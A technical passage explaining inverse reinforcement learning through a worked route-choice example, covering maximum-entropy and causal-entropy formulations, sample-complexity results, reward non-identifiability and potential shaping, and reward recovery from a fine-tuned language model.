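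The formula also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an observer records the soft-optimal traveller's trips and uses two features, "went through Y" and "waited at the bridge". Measured relative to X, their true weights are +1 and −4. The trajectory formula fits the data exactly with weights of −1 and 0, which describe a traveller who dislikes the Y road and doesn't mind waiting. This happens because the share of Y trips on which the bridge is up matches its true probability, and the formula can only reproduce that share with a waiting penalty of zero. If repairs meant that the bridge was up on only a quarter of trips, the real traveller would split trips evenly between the roads, but the fitted model would still predict that 27% go through Y.

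*Principles of Robot Autonomy* still gives the formula for stochastic environments. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) presents it as the trajectory distribution of a soft-optimal policy under general transitions, but this generally holds only when the transitions are deterministic.

### Maximum causal entropy

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixed this problem by extending the maximum-entropy principle to settings where information arrives step by step. Its method maximises the entropy of the agent's choices, where each choice can depend only on what the agent has seen so far.

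For the soft-optimal traveller, the choice of road contributes 0.58 to the entropy of the trajectory and the bridge 0.19. Only the 0.58 counts as causal entropy. If the observer maximised the total instead, with all rewards equal, the traveller would take Y two-thirds of the time simply because its outcome is less certain. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias. (Multiplying by q(τ) removes this particular bias, but leaves the optimism about outcomes.)

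Measuring the entropy of the actions given all the states in the trajectory, including later ones, wouldn't work either. If a trip includes a raised bridge, the traveller must have chosen Y, so the choice has no entropy given those states. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) explains "causal" as ruling out this use of future information.

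Gleave and Toyer derive the resulting policy for a finite number of steps. The main change from the 2008 derivation is that the unknowns are now the action probabilities πₜ(a | s), while the transition probabilities stay fixed. The problem is to maximise

E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

subject to matching the demonstrated feature expectations, with the action probabilities in each state adding up to one. As before, each constraint gets a multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to πₜ(a | s) to zero and rearranging gives

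log πₜ(a | s) = θ · f(s, a) + E[ later θ · f − log π, discounted | s, a ] − (a term that does not depend on a).

We write Qₜ(s, a) for the sum of the first two terms and Vₜ(s) for the last term, so that πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)). Because the probabilities add up to one, Vₜ(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Qₜ(s, a)) over the actions. The same expression for log π holds at the next step, and substituting it into the expected future terms reduces them to the discounted average of the next soft value. Q and V therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation at temperature 1, and the policy is soft-optimal. The gradient for θ is still the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. In the fitting algorithm, only the backward and forward passes need to account for the random transitions.

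In the backward pass, the trajectory formula averages Z over the possible next states and then takes the logarithm, while maximum causal entropy averages log Z, the soft value. At the drawbridge, the trajectory formula gives log((e⁰ + e⁻⁴)/2), about −0.675, and maximum causal entropy gives −2. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so for given weights the trajectory formula can overvalue actions with uncertain outcomes but never undervalue them.

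A correct formula for whole trajectories does exist, but it needs an additional term. Without discounting, the probability of a trajectory under the soft-optimal policy is

p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ) − V(start) − L(τ)),

where L(τ) adds up the agent's luck: the soft value of each state reached, minus the average soft value of the states it might have reached. For the traveller, L is +2 if the bridge is down and −2 if it is up. Including this term brings both probabilities to 13.4%. With deterministic transitions there is no luck, and the formula reduces to the one from 2008.

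Maximum causal entropy doesn't recover the waiting penalty either, because the traveller's choice of road depends only on the average reward of Y, which is the first weight plus half the second. The true weights (+1, −4), the weights from the trajectory formula (−1, 0) and infinitely many other pairs all give an average of −1 relative to X. The method leaves these pairs tied, which is correct because the traveller's choices can't distinguish them.

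### Divergence from a baseline

Snoswell and colleagues later gave the trajectory formula a rigorous derivation. They replaced the maximisation of entropy with the minimisation of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

minimise D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)),

subject to the same feature-matching constraints. The baseline q(τ) is the product of transition probabilities, and the solution is q(τ) exp(R(τ))/Z.

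The derivation is sound, but it does not remove the optimism. The only constraints on p are that its features match and that it is a probability distribution, so it need not follow the environment's transition probabilities. Departing from them only adds to the divergence. On trips through Y, raising the chance of a lowered bridge from 50% to 98% adds 0.60 to the divergence but 1.93 to the average reward, so the formula assigns the higher probability.

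The reformulation is still useful because it connects the method to relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which measures the divergence from a baseline policy as well as from the transitions. Snoswell and colleagues show that the two methods differ only in the baseline. If all trajectories have the same length, the maximum-entropy method is the relative-entropy method with a uniformly random baseline policy.

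### Learned reward functions and sampled gradients

A fixed list of features limits which rewards the method can find. Under the maximum-likelihood view, an observer can replace θ · f(s, a) with any adjustable function r_θ(s, a), such as a neural network. The gradient is then the average of ∇r_θ over the demonstrations minus its average under the model. For a weighted sum of features, ∇r_θ is f, so the gradient is the same as before.

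Gleave and Toyer warn that the maximum-entropy, feature-matching justification no longer holds for a non-linear reward, although such a reward seems to work well in practice. The likelihood may also have several local maxima. Alkır and colleagues use kernel methods to learn flexible rewards for large populations of interacting agents, with guarantees that their gradient ascent converges. They assume that the observer knows the demonstrators' long-run feature averages exactly. They tested their method in two simulated examples, on malware and consumer choice, by comparing the recovered policies with the expert's.

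The average over the demonstrations is easy to estimate, but the average under the model requires the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. In a large environment the observer cannot compute this policy state by state, and training it from scratch after every update would take a huge amount of computation.

Importance sampling avoids this by drawing trajectories from some other distribution g, called the proposal, and weighting each one by exp(R(τ))/g(τ). In a deterministic environment, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, and the weighted average of any feature estimates its average under the model.

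With the two routes that remain without the bridge, Z is 0.503 under the base reward. If g picks each route half the time, an X trip has weight 0.74 and a Y trip 0.27, averaging 0.503. If g picks Y only 1% of the time, the weights are 0.37 and 13.5. The average is still correct in the long run, but 61% of samples of 50 trips would contain no Y trip and give 0.37, which is 26% too low. The ideal proposal is the soft-optimal policy, because then every trip has a weight of exactly 0.503.

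Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, moves the proposal towards that ideal as the reward changes. It alternates between two updates:

1. Sample trajectories from the proposal, weight them, and take a gradient step on the reward.
2. Take a few reinforcement-learning steps to raise the proposal's expected reward plus entropy under the new reward.

The proposal doesn't need to be optimal before each reward update, because the weights correct for the difference. The original version also mixed in an approximation of the demonstrator's trajectories and needed special regularisation. The approach made maximum-entropy methods practical for simulated robots with continuous movements, but it relies on the deterministic trajectory formula, so the optimism can return in a random environment.

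Alternating updates are still used, for example in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines them with feature expectations estimated from samples. Adversarial methods instead train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and some of them use a reward that depends only on the state.

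An agent trained on a learned reward can behave well even if the reward captures nothing from the demonstrations. Many implementations give the agent zero reward once an episode ends, and some network designs force the reward to be positive until then. In a task where falling over ends the episode, any such reward encourages the agent to stay upright. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a constant positive reward produces seemingly competent movement in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

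### How the error shrinks with more demonstrations

Even with the right model, a finite set of demonstrations gives only an estimate of the weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses how quickly this estimate improves with more demonstrations for maximum causal entropy. The analysis assumes a finite number of steps, known transitions and temperature, n independent trajectories, and a reward that is a weighted sum of d bounded features. It also assumes that every change in the weights changes the behaviour, which rules out ties like the one at the drawbridge.

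The goal is to estimate the weights that would fit best with unlimited data. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some weighted sum of the features, these are the demonstrator's weights. Otherwise, they are only the best approximation the features allow.

Under these assumptions, the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n, and so does the excess divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the model's. Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning guaranteed a rate of only 1/√n for a comparable measure of excess loss. Cutting the bound tenfold now takes about ten times as many demonstrations, rather than 100 times as many. The new bound applies once n passes a threshold, which is higher when some combination of weights has little effect on behaviour. For deterministic transitions and a soft-optimal demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method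 can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights, up to logarithmic factors.

They measure the error in the weights by its effect on behaviour. For the traveller who takes Y 80% of the time, the weight is 1.386, and the large-sample formula gives a standard error of 2.5/√n after n trips, which is 0.25 after 100 trips and 0.025 after 10,000. For a traveller who takes Y 99% of the time, the standard error after 10,000 trips is 0.10, four times as large, because changing the weight barely changes the probability of a near-certain choice.

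Random transitions make the estimation harder, because the observer can mistake bad luck for preference. Suppose the observer of the drawbridge knows that the three outcomes have rewards −w, 0 and −4w, but not that w is 1. Of 100 trips, 27 go through Y, and the bridge is up on 17 of those. If the bridge is equally likely to be up or down, a result at least this bad occurs about one time in eight. The average reward per trip is −1.41w. Feature matching has to reproduce this average, which requires 41% of trips to go through Y, so it gives w = 0.36. Maximum likelihood uses only the traveller's choices and gives w = 0.99.

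With unlimited data the two methods agree, because the randomness averages out. In this example, feature matching needs about 6.5 times as many trips as maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy, according to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's large-sample formula. But when transitions are random, feature matching is still a convex problem, while maximum likelihood may not be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

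### What the estimate converges to

The assumption that every change in the weights affects behaviour fails if the features include a tie. At the drawbridge, raising the weight on Y by 1 and lowering the weight on waiting by 2 leaves the traveller's behaviour unchanged. After 100 trips, the observer can estimate the average reward of Y relative to X with a standard error of about 0.23. More trips will reduce this error, but no number of trips will determine the waiting penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these tied directions are the same whatever the true weights are, and that their analysis still applies if the observer treats tied weights as one.

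In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate a reward for every state and action without using a list of features. They first estimate the policy from one long run of N state–action pairs. Many rewards would produce that policy, differing by potential shaping (a discounted difference in some function of the state), so they choose the reward whose square is smallest on average along the demonstrator's path.

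Belomestny and colleagues' guarantees assume a known discount factor and temperature, a finite set of actions, and a policy that gives every action some minimum probability. The influence of the starting state must also fade quickly over the run. How fast the error shrinks depends on the state's dimension, d, and on m, which measures how smoothly each action's value varies with the state. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error shrinks like N^(−2m/(d + 2m)), where N is the amount of data. With m = 2, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 3,200 times as much in ten. They also prove a matching lower bound for the case where the function of the state is fixed in advance.

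These rates describe convergence to the chosen reward, which may not be the demonstrator's. Suppose the traveller returns to A after every trip, and treat the choice of road as a single repeated decision. At temperature 1, an 80–20 split fits any rewards of the form log 0.8 + c for Y and log 0.2 + c for X. The average squared reward over trips is smallest at c = 0.50, so the estimate converges to 0.28 for Y and −1.11 for X. If the traveller's actual rewards were 0.39 for Y and −1 for X, the data and the estimate would be the same. Belomestny and colleagues state that their criterion picks one representative from the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity. The undetermined part is one constant in this single-state example, but it becomes a function of the state when there are many states.

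## Why many rewards explain the same trajectories

With enough trajectories, an observer can estimate a soft-optimal agent's policy as precisely as they like. Once the policy is known, more data of the same kind do not help identify the reward behind it. Cao and colleagues proved exactly which rewards produce a given policy. There are infinitely many, one for every function of the state.

### The rewards that fit a policy

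The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the observer knows the transition probabilities, the temperature λ and the discount factor γ, which is below 1. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value:

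r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that action a can lead to from s.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that any reward with soft-optimal policy π and soft value v must be given by the formula above. The soft-optimal policy for a reward r is π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V is the soft value of r. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives that formula, with V in place of v.

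The other part is to check that this reward really does have v as its soft value. Let V be its actual soft value, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy. Putting the reward into the soft Bellman equation and simplifying gives

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(γ E[g(s′)]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it is at least exp(γ min g) and at most exp(γ max g). In the state where g is smallest, min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. In the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. The discrepancy g is therefore zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy formula gives π.

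The theorem as stated needs γ below 1 and a process that never ends, but Cao and colleagues give the same formula for a fixed number of steps. The only difference is that v must equal the known final reward at the end. For the traveller, the soft value at G is 0, and the observer can choose any soft values for A, X and Y. Here are four rewards that all produce the 80–20 split at λ = 1:

| Chosen soft values at A, X, Y | A to X | A to Y | X to G | Y to G |
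|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.609, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.609, 0, 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −1.609 | −0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, −3, 5 | 11.391 | 4.777 | −3 | 5 |

In every row, the total for the Y route is 1.386 higher than the total for the X route, and the traveller's choices determine only this difference.

### One free number per state

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions per state, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n numbers undetermined, which are the n values of v.

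The traveller's reward has four numbers, one for each step in the table. The policy gives only one constraint on them, the probability of choosing Y, so three remain free. With a million trips, we could estimate the 80% very accurately, but three numbers would still be free. Knowing the base reward doesn't narrow the possibilities either, because subtracting it from every compatible total reward leaves just as many candidates for the intrinsic reward.

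In a process that never ends, one of the n free numbers corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward. This shifts v by the same amount in every state and never changes a soft-optimal agent's behaviour, in this environment or any other with the same states and actions. The remaining n − 1 change how rewarding one state is relative to another.

If Ziebart and colleagues had given every transition in their Pittsburgh road network its own reward and observed trips to a single destination, about 300,000 degrees of freedom in the reward would have remained undetermined. They removed most of this freedom by assuming that the reward depends only on 22 features.

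Cao and colleagues also showed numerically that different rewards can produce nearly the same policy. They generated a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, and a random reward with 50 entries. They computed the soft-optimal policy for γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, then searched for a reward that would reproduce it. The search used the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. From six random starting points, it found rewards that did not match the true one, even though their policies differed from the true policy by only about one ten-thousandth.

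### Potential shaping

Changing v in the theorem alters the reward in a way already familiar from ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, for example by rewarding it for getting closer to its goal. But if the agent gains a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

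Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, that is zero wherever the process ends. Then replace the reward by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is a function of the state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s), leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This changes the return of every policy starting there by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

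*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the extra reward around a loop need not be zero, although people sometimes claim it is. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is −10 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. Each ordinary step then earns an extra −9 + 10 = 1, and the step into the goal earns an extra 10. An agent that circles forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that goes straight to the goal also collects 10, so circling has no advantage.

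Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If nothing is known about the environment or the original reward, potential shaping is the only kind of addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor and adding a constant.

Their result is about strict maximisers, but shaping also leaves a soft-optimal agent's policy unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that shaping lowers the soft Q of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The soft value of s also falls by Φ(s), so Q − V and the choice probabilities it determines stay the same.

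Cao and colleagues' theorem supplies the other direction. Suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy, with soft values v₁ and v₂. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = (v₂ − v₁)(s) − γ E[(v₂ − v₁)(s′)],

which is potential shaping with Φ = v₁ − v₂, averaged over the next state. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, the compatible rewards are therefore exactly the shaped versions of any one of them.

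### Moving the bonus from entering Y to leaving Y

The rewards in the top two rows of the table differ by a shaping term whose potential is Φ(Y) = −1.386 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Shaping subtracts 1.386 from the reward for the step into Y and adds 1.386 to the reward for the step out of it. Under one reward, the traveller might enjoy the view on the road from A to Y, and under the other, a café between Y and G.

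We cannot tell whether the reward comes from the view or the café, however many trips we observe. Everyone who enters Y also leaves it, so each trip through Y has a total reward of 1.386 under either explanation. At A, the traveller compares 0 for the X road with 1.386 for the Y road, whether the reward comes at once or one step later, and so chooses Y with probability 80%. Any given set of 100 trips is therefore as likely under one explanation as under the other, and the average reward per trip is 1.109 in both cases.

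The source of the bonus matters if the roads change. Suppose a new link from X to Y opens, with no view or café of its own, so the traveller can also go A–X–Y–G. If the bonus comes from the view between A and Y, the new path has no bonus. The three paths, with the new one last, then have weights of 1, 4 and 1, and 17% of trips take the new path. If the bonus comes from the café between Y and G, the weights are 1, 4 and 4, and 44% of trips take it.

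This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' result that shaping works in every environment, because their formula would also apply to the link. The link leads from a state with Φ = 0 to one with Φ = −1.386, so its shaped reward would be −1.386, which would cancel the café's reward and bring the share back to 17%. An observer who has seen only the old roads, and who writes down "1.386 for leaving Y, 0 for everything else", has no reason to penalise a road that did not exist. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the general point that a shaped reward learned under one set of transitions can lead to the wrong behaviour under another.

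### The earlier result in economics

Economists had reached much the same conclusion about dynamic discrete choice models. Rust showed in 1994 that choice data generally do not identify these models, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what else a researcher must assume. In their two-period model, the researcher has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the unobserved shocks, and the current and future utility of one reference option in every state. The data then uniquely determine the current utility of every other option. Any other set of these assumptions fits the data equally well but gives different utilities for the other options.

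The free function v plays the role of the reference option. Cao and colleagues treat the discount factor and the temperature as known, and the ambiguity is larger if these two are also unknown. For example, if the traveller receives the bonus on leaving Y and has a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the bonus has to be 1.54 instead of 1.386 to produce the same 80%. If the shocks are normally distributed with the same spread as the Gumbel shocks, the gap between the routes is about 1.53.

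Magnac and Thesmar also show that when the worth of the reference option is unknown, but the discount factor and the shocks are fixed, the data still determine the difference in worth between two plans. One plan is to take a given option now and the reference option next time, and the other is to take the reference option both times. Both plans continue with the best choices afterwards. For the traveller, with X as the reference option, this difference is the gap of 1.386 between the routes.

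### Features, unreachable states and chance outcomes

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features can make the weights identifiable, but only if no nontrivial combination of the features is a potential-shaping term. Two sets of weights give the same behaviour exactly when their rewards differ by v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some function v. Even linearly independent features can have a combination of this form.

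Suppose an observer of the two routes uses the features "entered Y" and "left Y". No single step has both, so neither is a multiple of the other. Their totals are equal on every trip, so only the sum of their weights affects the traveller's choice. The weights that gradient ascent finds therefore depend on where it starts. It changes both weights by the same amount in each round, so from weights of 0 and 0 it ends at 0.693 and 0.693, while from 1 and 0 it ends at 1.193 and 0.193. Both pairs sum to 1.386.

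Skalse and colleagues classify the ambiguity for several kinds of agent, allowing the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action:

| What the observer knows exactly | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal agent's policy | Potential shaping, and redistribution over next states |
| A soft-optimal agent's trajectories | The same, plus all rewards in places the agent cannot reach |
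| A strict maximiser's policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A strict maximiser's trajectories | The same, plus wide freedom in states the agent does not visit |

The older action-based model, in which an action's probability depends on the best possible continuation, provably leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as the soft-optimal one. Switching between the two can improve predictions, but it doesn't make more of the reward identifiable.

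A soft-optimal agent tries every action sooner or later, so with unlimited data the only unvisited states are those it cannot reach from its starting point. If every trip starts at A and no road leads from A to some town, the rewards in that town can be anything. In a finite data set, rarely used roads cause a similar problem. A turning that the traveller takes once in 1,000 trips is missing from 90% of samples of 100 trips. The observer can infer that the turning is unattractive, but not whether it is mildly unpleasant or disastrous.

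"Redistribution over next states" means raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another while keeping the average the same. The waiting penalty at the drawbridge was an example. Rewards of 0 with the bridge down and −4 with it up produce the same choices as −2 either way, or +10 and −14, because each pair averages −2.

After repairs that leave the bridge up on only a quarter of trips, the averages become −1, −2 and +4, and the predicted shares of trips through Y become 50%, 27% and 99%. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. An observer can pick any average reward for each action whose outcome probabilities change, and some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly will produce all of those averages under the new probabilities. If enough of the environment changes, the old behaviour therefore doesn't constrain the new behaviour.

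This extra ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem. In a fixed environment, a reward of this kind can describe the same behaviour, because only the average over next states affects behaviour. But the average of −2 depends on how often the bridge used to be raised, so the reward predicts the same 27% after the repairs, which is right only if the traveller doesn't mind whether the bridge is up. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore argue that this simpler kind of reward misses part of the problem. They also note that Metelli and colleagues have extended Cao and colleagues' results to environments with constraints and to bonuses other than entropy.

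### When the agent always takes the best action

For a strict maximiser, potential shaping is only a small part of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of compatible rewards. Any function Ψ of the state can serve as the optimal value. An action's average reward must then equal Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] if the agent considers that action best, and can be anything lower if not.

If a strict maximiser has one best action in each state, its policy only places inequalities on the reward. With n states and k actions, all nk numbers in the reward can vary within those inequalities, whereas a soft-optimal policy leaves only n of them free. For example, a strict maximiser who always goes through Y might prefer it to the other route by 0.01 or by 1,000, but a soft-optimal traveller with λ = 1 who goes through Y on 80% of trips must prefer it by ln 4, or about 1.386.

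An observer can't infer the overall scale of a strict maximiser's reward from its trajectories, because doubling every reward never changes what it does. The same doubling would raise the soft-optimal traveller's share of Y trips from 80% to 94%. An observer who doesn't know the temperature still can't infer the scale of the soft-optimal agent's reward, but can infer the relative sizes of different reward gaps.

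The ambiguity doesn't matter if the aim is only to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that trajectories from a strict maximiser, a soft-optimal agent or an agent that follows the action-based model contain enough information to do this. For example, any reward that fits a soft-optimal traveller's trips makes Y the better route. The ambiguity is therefore a problem only if two rewards that fit the data would lead to different results in the observer's intended use.

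### Whether the method assumes a short-sighted agent

One row of the table of compatible rewards fits a traveller with no foresight. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a | s), which at A is −1.609 for X and −0.223 for Y. A traveller who considers only the reward for the next step would also choose Y 80% of the time. Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by Manski that any data from an agent that looks ahead also fit some agent with a discount factor of zero.

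Cao and colleagues compare the maximum-entropy trajectory formula with the policy of a soft-optimal agent. They conclude that the formula implicitly makes π(a | s) proportional to exp(r(s, a)), as if the soft value were the same in every state. They write that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the demonstrator is "myopic".

The two routes show that the trajectory formula takes later rewards into account. If the bonus of 1.386 is on leaving Y, a short-sighted traveller at A sees a reward of 0 on both roads and splits the trips 50–50. The trajectory formula gives the trip through Y a weight of e^1.386 = 4 and the trip through X a weight of 1, so it predicts that 80% of trips go through Y.

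The claim is wrong because it leaves out part of the normalisation. Under the trajectory formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(r(s, a)) times the sum over everything that can follow it. That sum is 1 after moving to X and 4 after moving to Y, so it does not cancel. Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the trajectory formula is consistent with a soft-optimal agent when transitions are deterministic.

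The claim is more reasonable in random environments. The appendix considers an observer who fits the trajectory formula with a reward that can take any value for each state, action and time step. With λ = 1, the best fit is log π(a | s), up to a constant for each time step. Under this reward, the soft value is generally the same in every state, so looking ahead makes no difference to the agent.

In the drawbridge example, the trajectory formula fitted the traveller's choices with a reward of −1 for going through Y and 0 for waiting at the bridge. If the −1 applies at the turning, a short-sighted traveller with this reward would go through X on 73% of trips, the same share as the real traveller, who looks ahead to the bridge. The method doesn't assume that the traveller is short-sighted, but the reward it returns here can produce the same choices without foresight.

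### Several reward models from one language model

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) encountered a related ambiguity in *Insights from the Inverse* when they tried to recover the reward used to train a language model. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward. They then inferred a reward by comparing the fine-tuned models' non-toxic text with toxic text from before the fine-tuning.

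Their method is a maximum-margin method, closer to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm than to maximum entropy. It maximizes how far the non-toxic text scores above the toxic text. The researchers froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score.

On 500 sentences, half of them toxic, the reward inferred from the smaller model classified 84.15% correctly and the reward from the larger one 88.52%. Rewards inferred from poorly fine-tuned models did much worse, at about 50% for the smaller model, no better than guessing.

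Training produced 60 different reward models over 60 passes. For the smaller language model, Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight that performed similarly well, each with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.80. These eight scored the same kinds of sentence quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

Joselowitz and colleagues present this as an example of non-identifiability, but it is looser than the kind in Cao and colleagues' theorem. The eight reward models are snapshots from the same training run, and they are alike only in roughly how many sentences they classify correctly. The researchers did not show that all eight would produce the same language model. However, when they fine-tuned new models with a well-performing inferred reward, toxicity was about the same as with the original classifier.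 For the smaller model, 4.05% of outputs were toxic with the inferred reward and 4.19% with the classifier, compared with 5.59% before fine-tuning.

Much of the variation probably comes from the maximum-margin method. A language model's state is the text so far, and its transitions are deterministic because each new word leads to exactly one next state. If the fine-tuned model were soft-optimal with a known temperature, the ratio of the probabilities of two complete responses to the same prompt would determine the gap between their total rewards, just as the ratio of 80 to 20 determines the traveller's 1.386. Potential shaping could move reward from one word to another, but it could only shift the total rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same constant. The maximum-margin method does not use these probabilities. Its loss, as printed in the paper, also keeps falling as the gap between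 toxic and non-toxic text widens, so it does not fix the scale of the scores.

Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety of reward models as a strength, because a practitioner can pick the one that suits the task or average several. That is reasonable for training another model, but they also propose the method for auditing, which aims to find out what an existing model was trained to do. If an auditor picks the reward model that penalises toxicity most heavily, that choice reflects the auditor's priorities rather than the language model's training.

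## Estimating an intrinsic reward when the base reward is known

An observer who knows the base reward can estimate the intrinsic reward by estimating the total reward and subtracting the base reward. For the two routes at temperature 1, the total reward is 1.386 higher for Y and the base reward is 1 higher for X, so the intrinsic reward is 2.386 higher for Y.

Alternatively, the observer can put the base reward into the model as a fixed term and fit only the intrinsic reward. This gives the same answer as subtraction for the traveller, but it makes better predictions when the observer's features are too crude to express the base reward. It can also work when the observer doesn't know the base reward but has an agent that already follows it.

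### The likelihood with a base reward

Let r_b(τ) be the total base reward along a trajectory τ. In a deterministic environment at temperature 1, the model is

p(τ) = exp(r_b(τ) + θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(r_b(τ) + θ · f(τ)).

The features f and weights θ now describe only the intrinsic reward. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = (average base reward of the demonstrations) + θ · f̃ − log Z(θ).

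The first term does not depend on θ, so its derivative is zero. The derivative of log Z(θ) is again the average of the features under the model, which gives

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f].

This gradient has the same form as before. The base reward affects only the expected features, by changing how likely each trajectory is under the model. L is still concave. In the algorithm, exp(r_b(s, a) + θ · f(s, a)) replaces exp(θ · f(s, a)). For random transitions, the observer instead adds r_b to the reward in the soft Bellman equation.

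For the traveller, let the only feature again be "went through Y". The model's share of trips through Y is

P(Y) = e^(θ − 2) / (e⁻¹ + e^(θ − 2)).

At θ = 0 the model describes the traveller who cares only about the base reward and goes through Y on 26.9% of trips. The first gradient is therefore 0.8 − 0.269 = 0.531, compared with 0.3 when the model had no base reward. The model's share of trips through Y matches the observed 80% when e^(θ − 1) = 4, so θ = 1 + ln 4, or about 2.386. After 100 trips the standard error is 0.25, the same as for the total reward, because the base reward adds no uncertainty if the observer knows it exactly.

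Now suppose the Y road forks into two lanes. A trip's total base reward is −2 by one lane and −3 by the other, and the observer still records only whether the trip went through Y. Without the base reward, the model assigns 40% of trips to each lane. With it, the model assigns 58% to the better lane and 22% to the worse one. The observer can't get this prediction by fitting a total reward to the single feature and subtracting the base reward, because the two lanes have different base rewards.

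### Staying close to the base-only agent

Let p_b(τ) = exp(r_b(τ))/Z_b be the trajectory distribution of an agent that follows the base reward alone. The model above is then p_b(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The same distribution solves another problem:

minimise D(p ‖ p_b) = Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/p_b(τ))

subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1.

The Lagrange-multiplier derivation is the same as for maximum entropy, except that log p(τ) − log p_b(τ) replaces log p(τ). Its solution is the model above. Fitting an intrinsic reward on top of a base reward therefore means finding the behaviour that matches the demonstrated features and has the lowest relative entropy to the base-only agent's behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues' derivation has the same structure with a different baseline. If every trajectory has the same base reward, p_b is uniform and the problem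 becomes ordinary entropy maximisation.

For the traveller, the divergence between the observed 80–20 split and the base-only 27–73 split is 0.61. On the forked road, the observer has no data about the lanes, so the ratio between them stays at the base-only agent's value.

Engineers often use a similar penalty when they fine-tune an existing policy π_b. They maximise a new reward r_i minus λ times the divergence of the new policy π from π_b, so each step contributes, on average,

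r_i(s, a) + λ log π_b(a | s) − λ log π(a | s).

The last term is the usual entropy bonus, and the middle term acts as an additional reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, show that the result is the soft-optimal policy for the sum of the old and new rewards when the existing policy is soft-optimal, both policies have the same temperature, and the two rewards have equal weight.

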